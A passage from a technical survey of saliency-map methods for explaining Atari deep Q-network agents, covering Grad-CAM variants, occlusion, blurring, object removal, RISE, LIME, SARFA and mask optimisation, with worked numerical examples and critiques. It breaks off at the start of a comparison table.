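The oxygen bar and the collected divers always appear in the same places near the bottom of the screen, and averaging derivatives over all positions makes such displays look dimmer in the map. If a first-layer feature responds to the oxygen bar, with a derivative of 1 at the ten positions the bar covers and 0 at the other 390, its weight is 10/400, or 0.025. A fish feature with a derivative of 0.1 everywhere has a weight of 0.1, so at equal activation the fish looks four times as bright as the bar, although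 each bar position affects the Q-value ten times as much. This would explain the missing displays, but Rosynski and colleagues did not test it.

Rosynski and colleagues got their best maps from the first convolutional layer, whereas Cogswell and colleagues found that classifier maps became worse towards the earlier layers. Early filters in a classifier respond to edges and textures that many different objects share. In an Atari game, an 8 × 8 patch can contain an entire ball or most of a small sprite, so the first layer already produces something that looks like an object. Its finer grid also places highlights more accurately. Rosynski and colleagues say that the first layer was best for every agent and game, but they list second- and third-layer maps only for the recurrent agent on Seaquest.

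Maps from the later layers were less precise and often inverted, with dark objects on a bright background. Inversion also occurred at the first layer, especially in poorly trained agents. One cause may be the coding detail mentioned earlier. If the code takes feature maps before the rectifier, a fish detector has negative values wherever there is no fish. When fish lower the Q-value and the feature's weight is negative, the product is positive in empty water and negative at the fish, so the final step removes the fish and leaves the water bright. A feature that responds to empty space and has a positive weight would produce a similar map.

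Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to emphasise the fish that the agent was about to attack or avoid, but found no visible relationship between the map and the chosen action. They suggest that averaging made the differences too small to see. At the first layer, Grad-CAM can hardly produce such differences at all. Each unit there responds to only 8 × 8 pixels, so two identical fish swimming the same way produce nearly the same activations wherever they are. Grad-CAM multiplies both sets of activations by the same weights, so the fish look about equally bright even if the agent aims at one and ignores the other. The missing relationship therefore comes from a limit of the method and is not evidence of how the agent chooses. Guided backpropagation does not have this limit, so its maps could mark similar fish differently at different depths.

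### Guided Grad-CAM, G1 and G2

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to combine the fine detail of guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM's ability to tell classes apart. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. For the class "cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map confines the result to the cat, and the guided backpropagation map adds details such as the cat's stripes.

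Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, so it can show only what appears in both. The guided map of Seaquest marked the oxygen bar, but multiplying it by a Grad-CAM map that is zero there removes the bar. Inverted Grad-CAM maps are worse because they are zero at every object. Rosynski and colleagues found the combination very unstable for this reason and concluded that it revealed nothing beyond what the separate maps had shown. The guided map also described only the latest frame, while the Grad-CAM map merged all the input frames.

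Rosynski and colleagues developed two variants. G1Grad-Cam (G1) applies the guided rule during the backward pass of Grad-CAM. G2Grad-Cam (G2) multiplies the G1 map by the guided map, and it was as unstable as Guided Grad-CAM.

G1 avoids the cancellation in the first row of the table by setting negative derivatives to zero before averaging. The ball's weight is then 21 × 0.5 / 49, or about 0.21, and the ball shows up wherever it is. But this discards the sign of the ball's effect, so the ball shows up as support for "left" even when it is on the right, where it lowers Q(left).

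This matches what Rosynski and colleagues saw. G1 maps were inverted less often than Grad-CAM maps. For the dueling agent, G1 showed the ball, the paddle and their past positions on Breakout more clearly than any other method, but its maps were poor on Seaquest. Neither G1 nor Grad-CAM maps had a visible link to the chosen action.

### Highlights after 325 episodes

G1's most promising result came from the recurrent Q-learning agent on Seaquest early in training. After 325 episodes, the agent's G1 map marked the fish, the submarine and the number of lives left. The researchers found this map easier to interpret than those of the other methods. The agent's rewards did not show that it was learning until about 1,500 episodes, so the researchers estimate that G1 can show learning up to five times sooner than rewards can.

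An early warning like this could be valuable to someone about to spend days training an agent. Sensible highlights on the objects suggest that the image reaches the network correctly and that gradients flow back through it. The researchers also report that they found an error in how their code stacked the frames by visualising the dueling agent's network.

Grad-CAM's highlights do not explain the agent's decisions. Rosynski and colleagues note that an agent can recognise a fish without having learned how to respond to it.

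Like the guided maps from the same stage of training, the G1 map lacks a comparison with an untrained network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed Grad-CAM in a small classifier with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer. They proved that, with more than 20 filters, the expected score is positive wherever the image is not black, and that its guaranteed minimum grows with the brightness of the patch. The result holds even in areas whose connections to the output they had cut.

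The expected score is positive because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Before that step, each score in this random network is as likely to be negative as positive, so a given sprite would light up in about half of all untrained networks. The proof does not apply directly to the Seaquest maps, because a DQN has more layers and G1 changes the gradients, but it does show that bright sprites can appear on a heat map before any training. Which sprites light up may be random, so a fair comparison would need several untrained copies of the agent.

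After 5,300 episodes, the same agent was the best player in the study, but its first-layer G1 maps no longer had visible highlights anywhere in the video. A blank G1 map is therefore not reliable evidence that an agent has failed to learn.

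## Occlusion, blurring and object removal

Perturbation methods alter part of the screen and record how the Q-values change. They don't use the network's internal layers, so they avoid the errors that its position-dependent weights cause in Grad-CAM. But the researcher has to choose what replaces the altered pixels and how to combine the changes in Q-values into one score.

### The common procedure

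1. Run the network on the original frame stack, s, and note the Q-values and the chosen action, a.
2. Alter one region of the screen to get a new frame stack, s′.
3. Run the network on s′ and compute the region's score from the two sets of Q-values.
4. Restore the region and repeat the process elsewhere on the screen.

As with SmoothGrad, the code must keep explaining the original action, even if the agent would choose a different one on the altered frames.

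The researcher also has to decide which of the four frames to alter. If an alien in Space Invaders vanishes from only the latest frame, the stack looks as if a shot has just hit the alien. Covering the same square in all four frames completely removes a stationary object, but a fast-moving ball may be inside the square in only one of them.

### Occlusion

The simplest alteration is to cover a square with a single colour. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs to find out whether a classifier was using the object itself or only its surroundings. For a Q-value, the score of each square is

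S = Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a).

A positive score means that the visible region raised the Q-value of the chosen action, and a negative score means that it lowered it.

Huber and colleagues applied occlusion to DQNs using a formula from classifier software, 1 − Q(s′,a), where s′ is the occluded state. If the original Q-value is 10.4, a region with no effect scores −9.4 instead of 0. Every score shifts by the same amount, so the pixels keep their order, but the sign no longer shows whether a region raised or lowered the Q-value.

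The size of the square affects both the number of network runs and what the map can show. On an 84 by 84 screen, covering one pixel at a time takes 7,056 runs, while covering 4 by 4 squares takes 441. A very small square leaves most of an enemy visible, so the Q-value may hardly change. A large one can cover the ball and several bricks together, so the map cannot show which of them mattered.

Covering one region at a time can also miss objects that duplicate each other's effect. If two enemy shots are about to hit the agent's ship and either would destroy it, erasing one still leaves the other. Both shots therefore score near zero, although together they greatly lower the Q-value. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which scores each feature separately, may produce incorrect maps for this kind of reason.

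### Blurring

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues introduced the blur method for Atari in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blend the original frame with a blurred copy around one point:

s′ = s · (1 − M) + blur(s) · M.

The mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 with distance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Greydanus and colleagues describe blurring as adding uncertainty about position. For example, blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, which makes the agent less certain where the ball is.

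Their saliency score is half the sum of the squared changes in all the action outputs. They use the outputs before the softmax because these gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. A second map uses half the squared change in the state value. Squaring removes the sign, so neither map shows whether an object is good or bad for the agent. On Q-values, the action formula also exaggerates the importance of the game's score display, as in the three-action example. Huber and colleagues call their DQN version of this method Noise Sensitivity, although it uses blur.

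Greydanus and colleagues tested A3C agents that received one 80 by 80 frame at a time and had an LSTM to remember earlier ones. They scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames, and enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the screen. The notebook published with *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* computes the policy and state-value maps separately, which doubles the work. Each run of the network produces both outputs, so 256 altered frames would be enough for both maps.

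The researchers blurred only the current frame, leaving the agent's memory intact. In Pong, the resulting map marked little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. They attribute this to the ball's predictable motion, which means the agent does not need to see it in every frame. The ball's faintness on the map therefore does not mean that the agent was ignoring it. Blurring only the latest of a DQN's four input frames could produce a misleading map in the same way.

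Blurring alters small objects more than large ones. At the centre of the mask, a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels on black keeps only about 7 per cent of its brightness. The middle of a 10 by 10 sprite keeps about 80 per cent, and only the sprite's edges soften. A large enemy can therefore get a lower score than a small one that is equally important to the network's output.

### Removing whole objects

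In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues alter whole objects instead of fixed regions. They find the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object across the screen to find close matches. They then paint over one object at a time with the background colour and compute how much the chosen action's Q-value falls.

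Object saliency maps keep the sign of the change in Q-value, unlike the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. An object is "good" if removing it lowers the Q-value and "bad" if removing it raises it. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet would normally be good and a dangerous ghost bad. These labels describe the object's effect on the predicted reward, not necessarily on the choice of action.

Removing k objects one at a time requires k + 1 runs of the network, not the two per object that Iyer and colleagues give, because the original frame needs only one run. Even on a crowded screen, this is far fewer runs than occlusion needs. However, someone has to prepare templates for each game, and an object without a template cannot appear on the map.

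*Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018) replaces the templates with a segmentation algorithm that merges neighbouring pixels of similar brightness into objects. It fills the gap left by a removed object by inpainting, which extends the surrounding pixels into the gap, instead of using a flat background colour. This version needs less preparation, but for Space Invaders Sundar merged every component smaller than five pixels into its surroundings, so a shot smaller than that could not get its own score.

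Sundar justifies focusing on objects with an experiment on adversarial noise, meaning small pixel changes calculated to make the agent choose a different action. In example frames from Freeway and Space Invaders, when the permitted size of the noise was small enough, it fell only on objects. This suggests the chosen action was most sensitive to those pixels, but it doesn't show what would happen if a whole object disappeared.

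### Random masks: RISE and LIME

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed for image classifiers, hides many parts of the image at once. It fills a coarse grid with random zeros and ones, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. After N masks M₁ to M_N, each of whose grid cells is 1 with probability p, the score of pixel i is

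S(i) = (1 / pN) · Σ Q(s · Mₖ, a) · Mₖ(i), with the sum over all N masks.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets this as the average output when the pixel stays visible. In the earlier example, some masks hide both enemy shots, so both shots can affect the map.

Large Q-values make RISE scores noisier. Suppose every masked frame had a Q-value of 50, so that no pixel mattered. With 1,000 unsmoothed masks and p at 0.5, chance differences in how often each pixel stays visible would still give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.6. For a class probability, which cannot exceed 1, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.03. Subtracting the original frame's Q-value from every masked one before averaging would remove this source of noise.

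LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) grey out random sets of superpixels, record the network's outputs and fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are visible. Samples closer to the original image count for more in the fit, and each superpixel's score is its coefficient in the model. If the network's response is far from linear, there may be no linear model that fits well, though the researcher can measure the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that training the linear model adds uncertainty. On Atari, if the segmentation merges the ball with the background, LIME cannot score the ball separately.

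### SARFA

SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) changes how saliency is scored but keeps existing ways of altering the input. Puri and colleagues remove chess pieces one at a time, and on Atari they use the blur from Greydanus and colleagues. Their score is meant to be high only for features that specifically support the chosen action.

The first part of the score is the fall in the chosen action's softmax probability:

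Δp = P(s,a) − P(s′,a).

The second part checks whether the alteration also changed the balance among the other actions. It leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest:

R(s,b) = exp(Q(s,b)) / Σ exp(Q(s,c)), with the sum over all actions c except a.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far this set of probabilities has moved:

D = Σ R(s′,b) · ln(R(s′,b) / R(s,b)), with the sum over all actions b except a.

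D is zero if the balance is unchanged and grows without limit as it shifts. Puri and colleagues convert D into a number between 0 and 1, and combine it with Δp using a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either part is low:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp).

In the three-action example, the agent goes right, and a researcher erases the score display, the ball or the enemy.

| Erased object | Fall in P(right), Δp | Divergence, D | K | SARFA score |
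|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 0.16 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Enemy | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.26 |

Erasing the score display lowers all three Q-values equally, so the display gets no saliency. Erasing the ball raises the Q-values of "left" and "wait" by the same 0.2, so the difference between them doesn't change and K stays at 1.

The second part should suppress features like the enemy, because erasing the enemy changes only the value of waiting. Yet the enemy scores almost as high as the ball, because when Δp is much smaller than K, the harmonic mean is close to 2Δp and K has little influence. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the ball would score 0.97 and the enemy 0.60, although the agent would play the same way. The reward scale therefore affects how strongly SARFA discounts such features.

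Huber and colleagues' preprint gives a different formula, in which K is the divergence itself. That would reverse the result, giving the ball a score of 0 and the enemy 0.14. This may be a mistake in the write-up that does not affect their code, but anyone implementing SARFA should use the original formula.

Puri and colleagues define the score to lie between 0 and 1. If erasing an object raises the chosen action's probability, Δp is negative and the harmonic mean is no longer meaningful. The code can set such scores to zero, but the map then omits every object whose presence lowered the action's probability.

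The main tests of SARFA come from chess. The harmonic mean of its two parts matched the pieces that experts had marked better than either part alone, or their average, geometric mean or minimum. Puri and colleagues also gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with saliency maps as hints. The players solved 72 per cent with SARFA maps, 57 per cent with no map, 41 per cent with maps using Greydanus and colleagues' score and 25 per cent with maps of the fall in the Q-value. The researchers write that the maps of the fall in the Q-value were marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures.

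A map that helps people find the right move is useful, but the puzzle results do not measure fidelity. They are also weak evidence about maps for a DQN, because they come from Stockfish, which computes its values by searching through future moves.

### What the methods need and what they cost

All six methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) therefore classify the blur method and SARFA as model-agnostic in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, meaning they can explain any type of model. However, the outputs must be the Q-values, not just the agent's joystick moves. The blur score and SARFA need the Q-value of every action, while the other methods need only that of the chosen action.

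| Method | Alteration | Score | Altered frames per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Coloured square | Fall in the chosen Q-value | 441 with 4 × 4 squares |
| Blur | Local Gaussian blur | Half the sum of squared changes in all outputs | 256 in the original paper |
| Object removal | Object painted in the background colour | Fall in the chosen Q-value, with its sign | One per object |
| RISE | Random dimming of many areas | Average Q-value when the pixel is visible | 4,000 to 8,000 for classifiers, 500 to 3,000 in DQN trials |
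| LIME | Random sets of superpixels removed | Weight in a linear model | 1,000 to 3,000 in DQN trials |
| SARFA | Any, usually blur on Atari | Harmonic mean of Δp and K | Same as for the chosen alteration |

Huber and colleagues timed most of these methods for DQNs on a single graphics card. Occlusion took about 11 seconds per map with one-pixel squares and 2.8 seconds with 2 by 2 squares. Blurring took about 23 seconds at a radius of one pixel, 5.8 at two and 0.3 at ten. RISE took about 5 seconds with 3,000 masks. LIME took between about 1 and 34 seconds, depending mainly on how finely it divided the screen. Huber and colleagues limited their final settings to about three seconds per map, but at that speed, maps for 1,000 game states still take 50 minutes. A gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass.

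### What should replace a removed pixel?

Covering an object with black removes it cleanly from a black background, which is why Huber and colleagues describe this as "deleting" features. In Seaquest, however, a black square in the blue water may look like an object. The gaps in the Breakout wall are already black, so they score zero, as they do with integrated gradients. Puri and colleagues recognise the same limit in chess, where an empty square can be essential to a move, and suggest adding pieces to measure its importance.

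Covering part of an image with a grey square can add evidence as well as remove it. Greydanus and colleagues note that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that a photograph shows an elephant. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) gives an example from handwritten digits, where a grey square on the plain background might look like a 0 or part of an 8. In Breakout, a small grey square on black could look like a second ball. Sliding the square across the screen would then measure where an extra ball would affect the Q-value, and the saliency map could highlight empty places along a ball's possible path.

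*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels. This avoids a uniform colour but still adds something new to a black screen. If the noise differs between the four frames, it may also look like motion.

Blurring adds no sharp edges, but it leaves the middle of a large flat area unchanged. Petsiuk and colleagues found that blurring small regions of photographs removed too little information, because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. Blurring does, however, almost remove a tiny ball on a black background. It can also partly fill a narrow gap. If a white wall has a long black gap four pixels wide, blurring makes the centre of the gap about half as bright as the wall, so the gap can receive a saliency score that it would not receive with black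 occlusion.

Painting over an object with the game's background comes closest to removing only that object. The researcher still has to know what was behind it, and inpainting only estimates this from the surrounding pixels.

A DQN may give a black screen a higher Q-value than the original frame, which is another problem for methods that hide much of the screen. Hiding more of the screen can then raise the Q-value, so RISE could give its lowest scores to the pixels that support the original prediction. Occluding small squares is less affected because most of the screen stays visible.

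### Frames that do not occur in play

Some altered frames also occur in normal play. A Pac-Man screen with one pellet missing appears in almost every game, so the network has had a chance to learn its value during training. But a Pong screen without the agent's paddle never occurs, so training has never corrected the Q-values the network outputs for it. If removing the paddle changes the Q-values a lot, the change may reflect how the network responds to a strange image rather than how it uses the paddle in normal play.

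Even when an altered frame looks realistic, the change in the Q-value may not measure what the researcher intended. In Breakout, the ball is missing from the screen after the player loses a life and before the next serve. Erasing the ball during play produces a similar screen, so the fall in the Q-value may reflect the lower expected reward after losing the ball. It does not show whether the ball's exact position matters. Moving the ball a few pixels in every frame would test that more directly.

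Comparing maps made with different reference values can reveal some of these problems. If an enemy scores highly when the researcher paints it black but not when they blur it, the score depends on the type of alteration. Agreement between the maps is more reassuring, but both altered frames could still be unlike anything the agent has seen. In chess, Puri and colleagues can skip illegal positions, such as those without a king. Atari has no equivalent rules for screens, so the researcher has to judge which altered frames the game could produce.

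## Masks found by optimisation

Mask optimisation uses gradient descent to find the region to alter, whereas the perturbation methods above alter regions that a researcher fixes in advance or picks at random. The optimised region can therefore have any shape and include several objects. For example, one mask could cover both of the enemy shots that score near zero when a researcher erases them one at a time.

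The original method relies on the fixed range of class probabilities, so several parts of it have to change for Q-values.

### The search on an image classifier

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) give each pixel i a mask value m(i) between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the pixel unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it with a reference value, which can come from an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. Values in between partly replace the pixel.

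If xₘ is the altered image and p(xₘ) is the probability of the class, the deletion version of the method minimises

λ · Σ (1 − m(i)) + p(xₘ), with the sum over all pixels.

The first term grows with the area removed, and the second shrinks as the class disappears. The number λ sets the price of removing a pixel. The preservation version looks for the smallest region that is enough for the class, by minimising

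λ · Σ m(i) − p(xₘ).

The two versions can give different maps. If a photograph shows two flutes, the deletion mask has to remove both, but the preservation mask needs to keep only one.

The classifier's weights stay fixed during the search. Each step runs the classifier forwards and backwards once and then adjusts the mask, and Fong and Vedaldi use 300 steps per image. They start with a circular mask in the middle of the image, just large enough to remove nearly all of the class probability. Starting with part of the image already removed helps when evidence is duplicated. In an intact frame with two deadly shots, slightly dimming one hardly changes the Q-value, so the gradient towards removing either is small.

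Anyone can check a mask found this way by editing the image. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the spoon, the probability of that label fell from 0.610 to 0.015. Blurring the jar of sauce lowered it only to 0.351.

### Guarding against adversarial masks

A search with this much freedom can also find patterns that disrupt the network's prediction without removing anything relevant. In a photograph of a maypole, one of Fong and Vedaldi's early masks left the pole intact but added sharp shapes to the sky, which lowered the probability of "maypole" from 0.957 to practically zero.

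Their full objective for deletion is

λ₁ · Σ (1 − m(i)) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m(i)|^β + the average of p(xₘ) over small random shifts.

It contains the following safeguards, together with two choices about how to make the mask.

- The smoothness penalty in the middle charges for differences between neighbouring mask values. With β at 3, as in the paper, an abrupt jump from 0 to 1 costs 1, while four steps of 0.25 cost only 0.06 in total.
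- The shifts, or jitter, move the image under the mask by up to 3 pixels, so a pattern that works only in one exact position gains little.
- The mask is a coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells. The code enlarges it eight times and blurs it, which leaves no room for fine detail.
- Blur serves as the reference value because flat colours and noise can create sharp contrasts more easily.

To test whether these measures worked, Fong and Vedaldi reduced their masks to plain shapes and used them to perturb 5,000 images with blur, noise or a constant colour. The class probability dropped quickly with all three, although they had optimised the masks using only blur. A mask that relied on a trick would probably have stopped working after these changes.

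The same safeguards are a problem for Atari. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks missed very small objects, and attributed this to the size and smoothness penalties. With the same enlargement, the mask for an 84 by 84 screen would have only about 10 by 10 cells, each larger than the ball in Breakout. Jitter also means that a mask must be much larger than a small object to remove it reliably. With shifts of 0 to 3 pixels across and down, a mask that exactly fits a 2 by 2 ball would miss it completely at 12 of the 16 possible shifts. Removing the ball at every shift takes a mask of 5 by 5 pixels, about six times the ball's area.

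The jitter should also shift the mask over a fixed screen instead of shifting the screen. Moving a photograph by 3 pixels rarely changes what it shows, but a DQN has separate weights for each screen position, so moving the whole screen can change its Q-values even if the mask removes nothing.

### A Q-value has no floor

The simplest adaptation keeps both penalties and replaces the class probability with Q(sₘ,a), where sₘ is the masked frame stack and a is the action the agent chose on the intact one:

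λ₁ · Σ (1 − m(i)) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m(i)|^β + the average of Q(sₘ,a) over small random shifts.

For a classifier, the last term cannot fall below zero. Once the probability of "flute" is down to 0.0007, removing more of the picture can barely lower the term, so the size penalty dominates and shrinks the mask.

A search for the mask that most reduces a Q-value can keep reducing it after erasing the objects that mattered most to the prediction. Suppose an agent in Space Invaders has a Q-value of 10, mostly because of aliens it is about to hit. Erasing those aliens lowers the Q-value to 7. The search could then lower it to 4 by erasing the shields, so that the ship looks exposed. With a grey reference value, it might even turn half-removed pixels into something that resembles enemy fire. The final mask would show how to make the state look disastrous, not what the original prediction of 10 depended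 on.

Preservation has the opposite problem, because subtracting the Q-value rewards any change that raises it. The search can therefore erase every enemy on the screen. In Breakout, with black as the reference value, it could cut a tunnel through the brick wall. A classifier's probability cannot rise above 1, so there is little to gain from altering a photograph that the classifier already recognises.

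Both versions therefore need a target. For preservation, the squared difference between Q(sₘ,a) and Q(s,a) is zero when the mask keeps the Q-value exactly and grows if the Q-value moves either way. For deletion, a researcher can replace the Q-value with

max(0, Q(sₘ,a) − c),

which stops falling once the Q-value reaches a chosen level, c. The Q-value of a fully blurred screen may seem a natural choice for c, since Fong and Vedaldi measure their starting mask against a fully blurred image. But a DQN may value that screen more highly than the real one, in which case the term is zero from the start and the search removes nothing. Setting c to Q(s,a) − 1 avoids this. The map then shows the smallest region whose removal lowers the predicted reward by 1.

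### One size penalty gives different masks

Fong and Vedaldi set λ₁ to 0.0001 by default. Ignoring the smoothness penalty, removing one cell of the grid is then worthwhile if it lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001. This threshold means roughly the same thing for every photograph because probabilities always range from 0 to 1.

The Q-values of Huber and colleagues' Pac-Man agent were about 1 in some states and 50 in others. Suppose that the penalty for removing a cell is 0.1 and that each object covers four cells, so the penalty for removing an object is 0.4. In a state with a Q-value of 1, removing a power pill that accounts for 30 per cent of the Q-value lowers it by 0.3. This is less than the penalty, so the map does not mark the pill. In a state with a Q-value of 50, removing a distant pellet that accounts for 1 per cent lowers the Q-value by 0.5, which exceeds the penalty,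 so the map marks the pellet.

Squared differences make the problem worse, because a Q-value 50 times as large gives a squared difference 2,500 times as large for the same percentage change. Dividing by the original Q-value fails when that value is near zero, as it does for other perturbation maps.

The search could instead fix the mask's area, for example by finding the mask that covers 5 per cent of the screen and lowers the Q-value most. Without a smoothness penalty, multiplying all the Q-values by 50 would then leave the best mask unchanged. However, the mask would cover 5 per cent of the screen even if the network relied on a single small object, so a researcher would have to compare masks of several sizes.

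### Preserving the Q-value, the advantage or the action

A preservation mask also depends on what it has to preserve. To shorten the formulas, let

C(m) = λ₁ · Σ m(i) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m(i)|^β

be the cost of the region that the mask keeps. A mask that preserves the chosen action's Q-value minimises

C(m) + (Q(sₘ,a) − Q(s,a))².

One that preserves the advantage minimises

C(m) + (A(sₘ,a) − A(s,a))²,

where A is the action's lead over the mean Q-value. And one that preserves the choice of action minimises

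C(m) + max(0, κ + max Q(sₘ,b) − Q(sₘ,a)), with the inner maximum over all actions b except a.

The last term is zero once the chosen action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least the margin κ. The search needs this margin because the choice of action is discrete and so provides no gradient.

The earlier three-action game shows how much these masks can differ. The Q-values for left, right and wait are 10.0, 10.4 and 9.9. Suppose the screen also contains a bonus item that adds 0.1 to the Q-value of "right", the objects' effects are additive, and the penalty for keeping an object is negligible. With κ at 0.1, the masks keep the following objects.

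| Mask preserves | Score display | Ball | Enemy | Bonus item | Agent's action on the masked frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of "right" | kept | kept | removed | kept | wait |
| Advantage of "right" | removed | kept | kept | kept | right |
| Choice of "right" | removed | kept | kept | removed | right |

The first mask preserves the Q-value of "right" exactly, but the agent would no longer choose "right" because nothing left on the screen lowers the Q-value of waiting. The second preserves the Q-value lead of "right" exactly, including the small part that comes from the bonus item. The third drops the bonus item because "right" still has the highest Q-value without it.

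Preserving the choice of action has its own weakness, because a DQN prefers some action even on a blank screen. If that action is "fire", and it leads by more than κ, an empty mask satisfies the objective in every state where the agent fires. The map is then blank even if the agent fired because of something on the screen. A classifier with 1,000 labels is much less likely to give a blank image the right label by chance.

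Searching for the smallest region whose deletion changes the action is no more reliable in a game like Seaquest, where Wang and colleagues measured an average action gap of 0.04. Deleting almost any region could reverse such a small gap, so the search might stop at the first region it tries.

### A moving ball in four frames

A photograph needs only one mask, but a DQN receives four frames, and a mask can have separate values for each. Suppose a ball moves 4 pixels per frame and appears at positions 10, 14, 18 and 22. With separate values, the search can erase the ball at position 18 and leave the others. The last two visible positions are then 14 and 22, so the ball may look twice as fast. If the Q-value falls because a ball that fast would get past the paddle, the map will mark the ball in the third frame as important, since a small mask there is enough to change the ball's apparent speed.

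Sharing one mask between the frames does not solve this, because a mask over position 22 erases the ball only from the latest frame. Covering the ball's whole path makes the size penalty about four times as large, so the penalty favours the smaller, misleading mask.

A better design gives each object a single mask value and applies it wherever the object appears in the stack. This requires templates or a segmentation algorithm, as in object removal. The design may make gradient descent unnecessary. Eight objects, for example, can be present or absent in only 256 combinations, so a researcher could try them all with fewer runs of the network than the original search needed for its 300 steps.

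A literature search found no quantitative test of per-image masks on an Atari Q-network, although it may have missed one. The problems above follow from the objectives, but it is unknown how often they spoil a map in practice.

### Training a network to draw the masks

At 300 optimisation steps per frame, masks for 1,000 game states take 300,000 forward and backward passes. Learned-mask methods instead train a second network to produce masks, using many frames of one agent's play. After training, this network needs only one pass for each new frame.

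Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, did this for PPO agents on Atari and in Duckietown, a driving simulator. They first trained an agent, froze its weights and recorded 50,000 steps of its play. They then trained a decoder that turns the agent's own convolutional features into a mask. The loss has two terms:

½ · |π(sₘ) − π(s)|² + α · Σ m(i),

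where π is the agent's policy output. The first term keeps the agent's behaviour the same on the masked frame, and the second keeps the mask small. All four frames share the same mask.

The obvious way to adapt this method to a DQN would be to replace π with the list of Q-values. The mask would then have to preserve the state value as well, so it would keep the score display. Subtracting the mean Q-value from each list first would restore the focus on behaviour.

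Shi and colleagues remove pixels by multiplying them by the mask, which turns them black. This failed on Tennis, where an important feature is already black. They had to brighten every pixel slightly before applying the mask.

The size penalty can also help rank features. When Shi and colleagues trained masks with increasing values of α in Duckietown, the masks shrank towards the inner edges of the lane markings and the parts nearest the car. A feature that stays in the mask under a large penalty is presumably more important to the agent than one that drops out under a smaller penalty.

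In Duckietown, the masked agent earned a higher average return than the original on nine of ten maps. The researchers conclude that the masks keep relevant information and filter out the rest. But the higher return is a reason to doubt the masks as explanations, because if the agent drives better with the background hidden, the background was affecting its driving, and a faithful map should show that. Some of the masks did highlight the background. In one failure, the highlights drifted from the road marking to grass and a lake before the agent got stuck.

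Their comparison with other methods on Atari is even less direct, because they trained new policies that could see only the pixels each method selected.

| Game | Learned mask | Blur | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

These average returns show that the learned masks kept the pixels most useful for learning the game. They do not show which pixels the frozen agent used, because a mask that included a helpful object that agent ignored would also do well in this test.

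### VisionMask

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) introduces VisionMask, which produces a separate mask for each action without updating the agent's weights. A standard image-segmentation network learns the masks from 8,000 recorded steps per Atari game. For each action, the code builds one frame that keeps what the mask selects and another that keeps everything else, fills the gaps with the game's background, and feeds both frames to the agent.

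Training combines three losses. Let z(k,b) be the agent's score for action b on the frame masked for action k, before the softmax, and let a be the action the agent chose. The action loss, leaving out a constant factor, is

−ln( exp z(a,a) / Σ exp z(a,b) ) − ln( exp z(a,a) / Σ exp z(k,a) ),

with the first sum over all actions b and the second over all masks k. The first half is small if the agent still prefers a when it sees only what the mask for a selects. The second is small if a scores higher with its own mask than with the masks of other actions.

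The feature loss is computed on frames that show only what the masks leave out. It is lowest when the agent gives every action the same probability on those frames, which would mean that nothing useful remains in them. The area loss penalises the difference between each mask's average value and a target, such as 10 per cent of the screen. The paper describes the target as a maximum, so that masks for rejected actions can be empty, but the printed formula also penalises masks below the target. The size of a VisionMask map may therefore reflect the target more than how much of the screen the agent needs.

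The second half of the action loss is a problem if the scores are Q-values, because the state value can affect it. The softmax in the first half compares actions on the same masked frame, so the state value cancels, but the second half compares the same action on different masked frames, where the state value can differ. In the three-action game, suppose the masks for "left" and "wait" hide the score display and the mask for "right" keeps it. The Q-value of "right" is then 10.4 with its own mask and 7.4 with the others. This difference alone lowers the second half of the loss from 1.10 to 0.09. Marking the display in a DQN's map can therefore lower the loss, even though the display has no effect on the choice of action.

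The researchers used an insertion test to compare VisionMask with five other methods. They recorded the probability of the chosen action, and the table gives the area under the curve as a percentage. Explainer is the closest to VisionMask in design because it also learns masks, but it comes from image classification.

| Environment | Agent | VisionMask | Explainer | RISE | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
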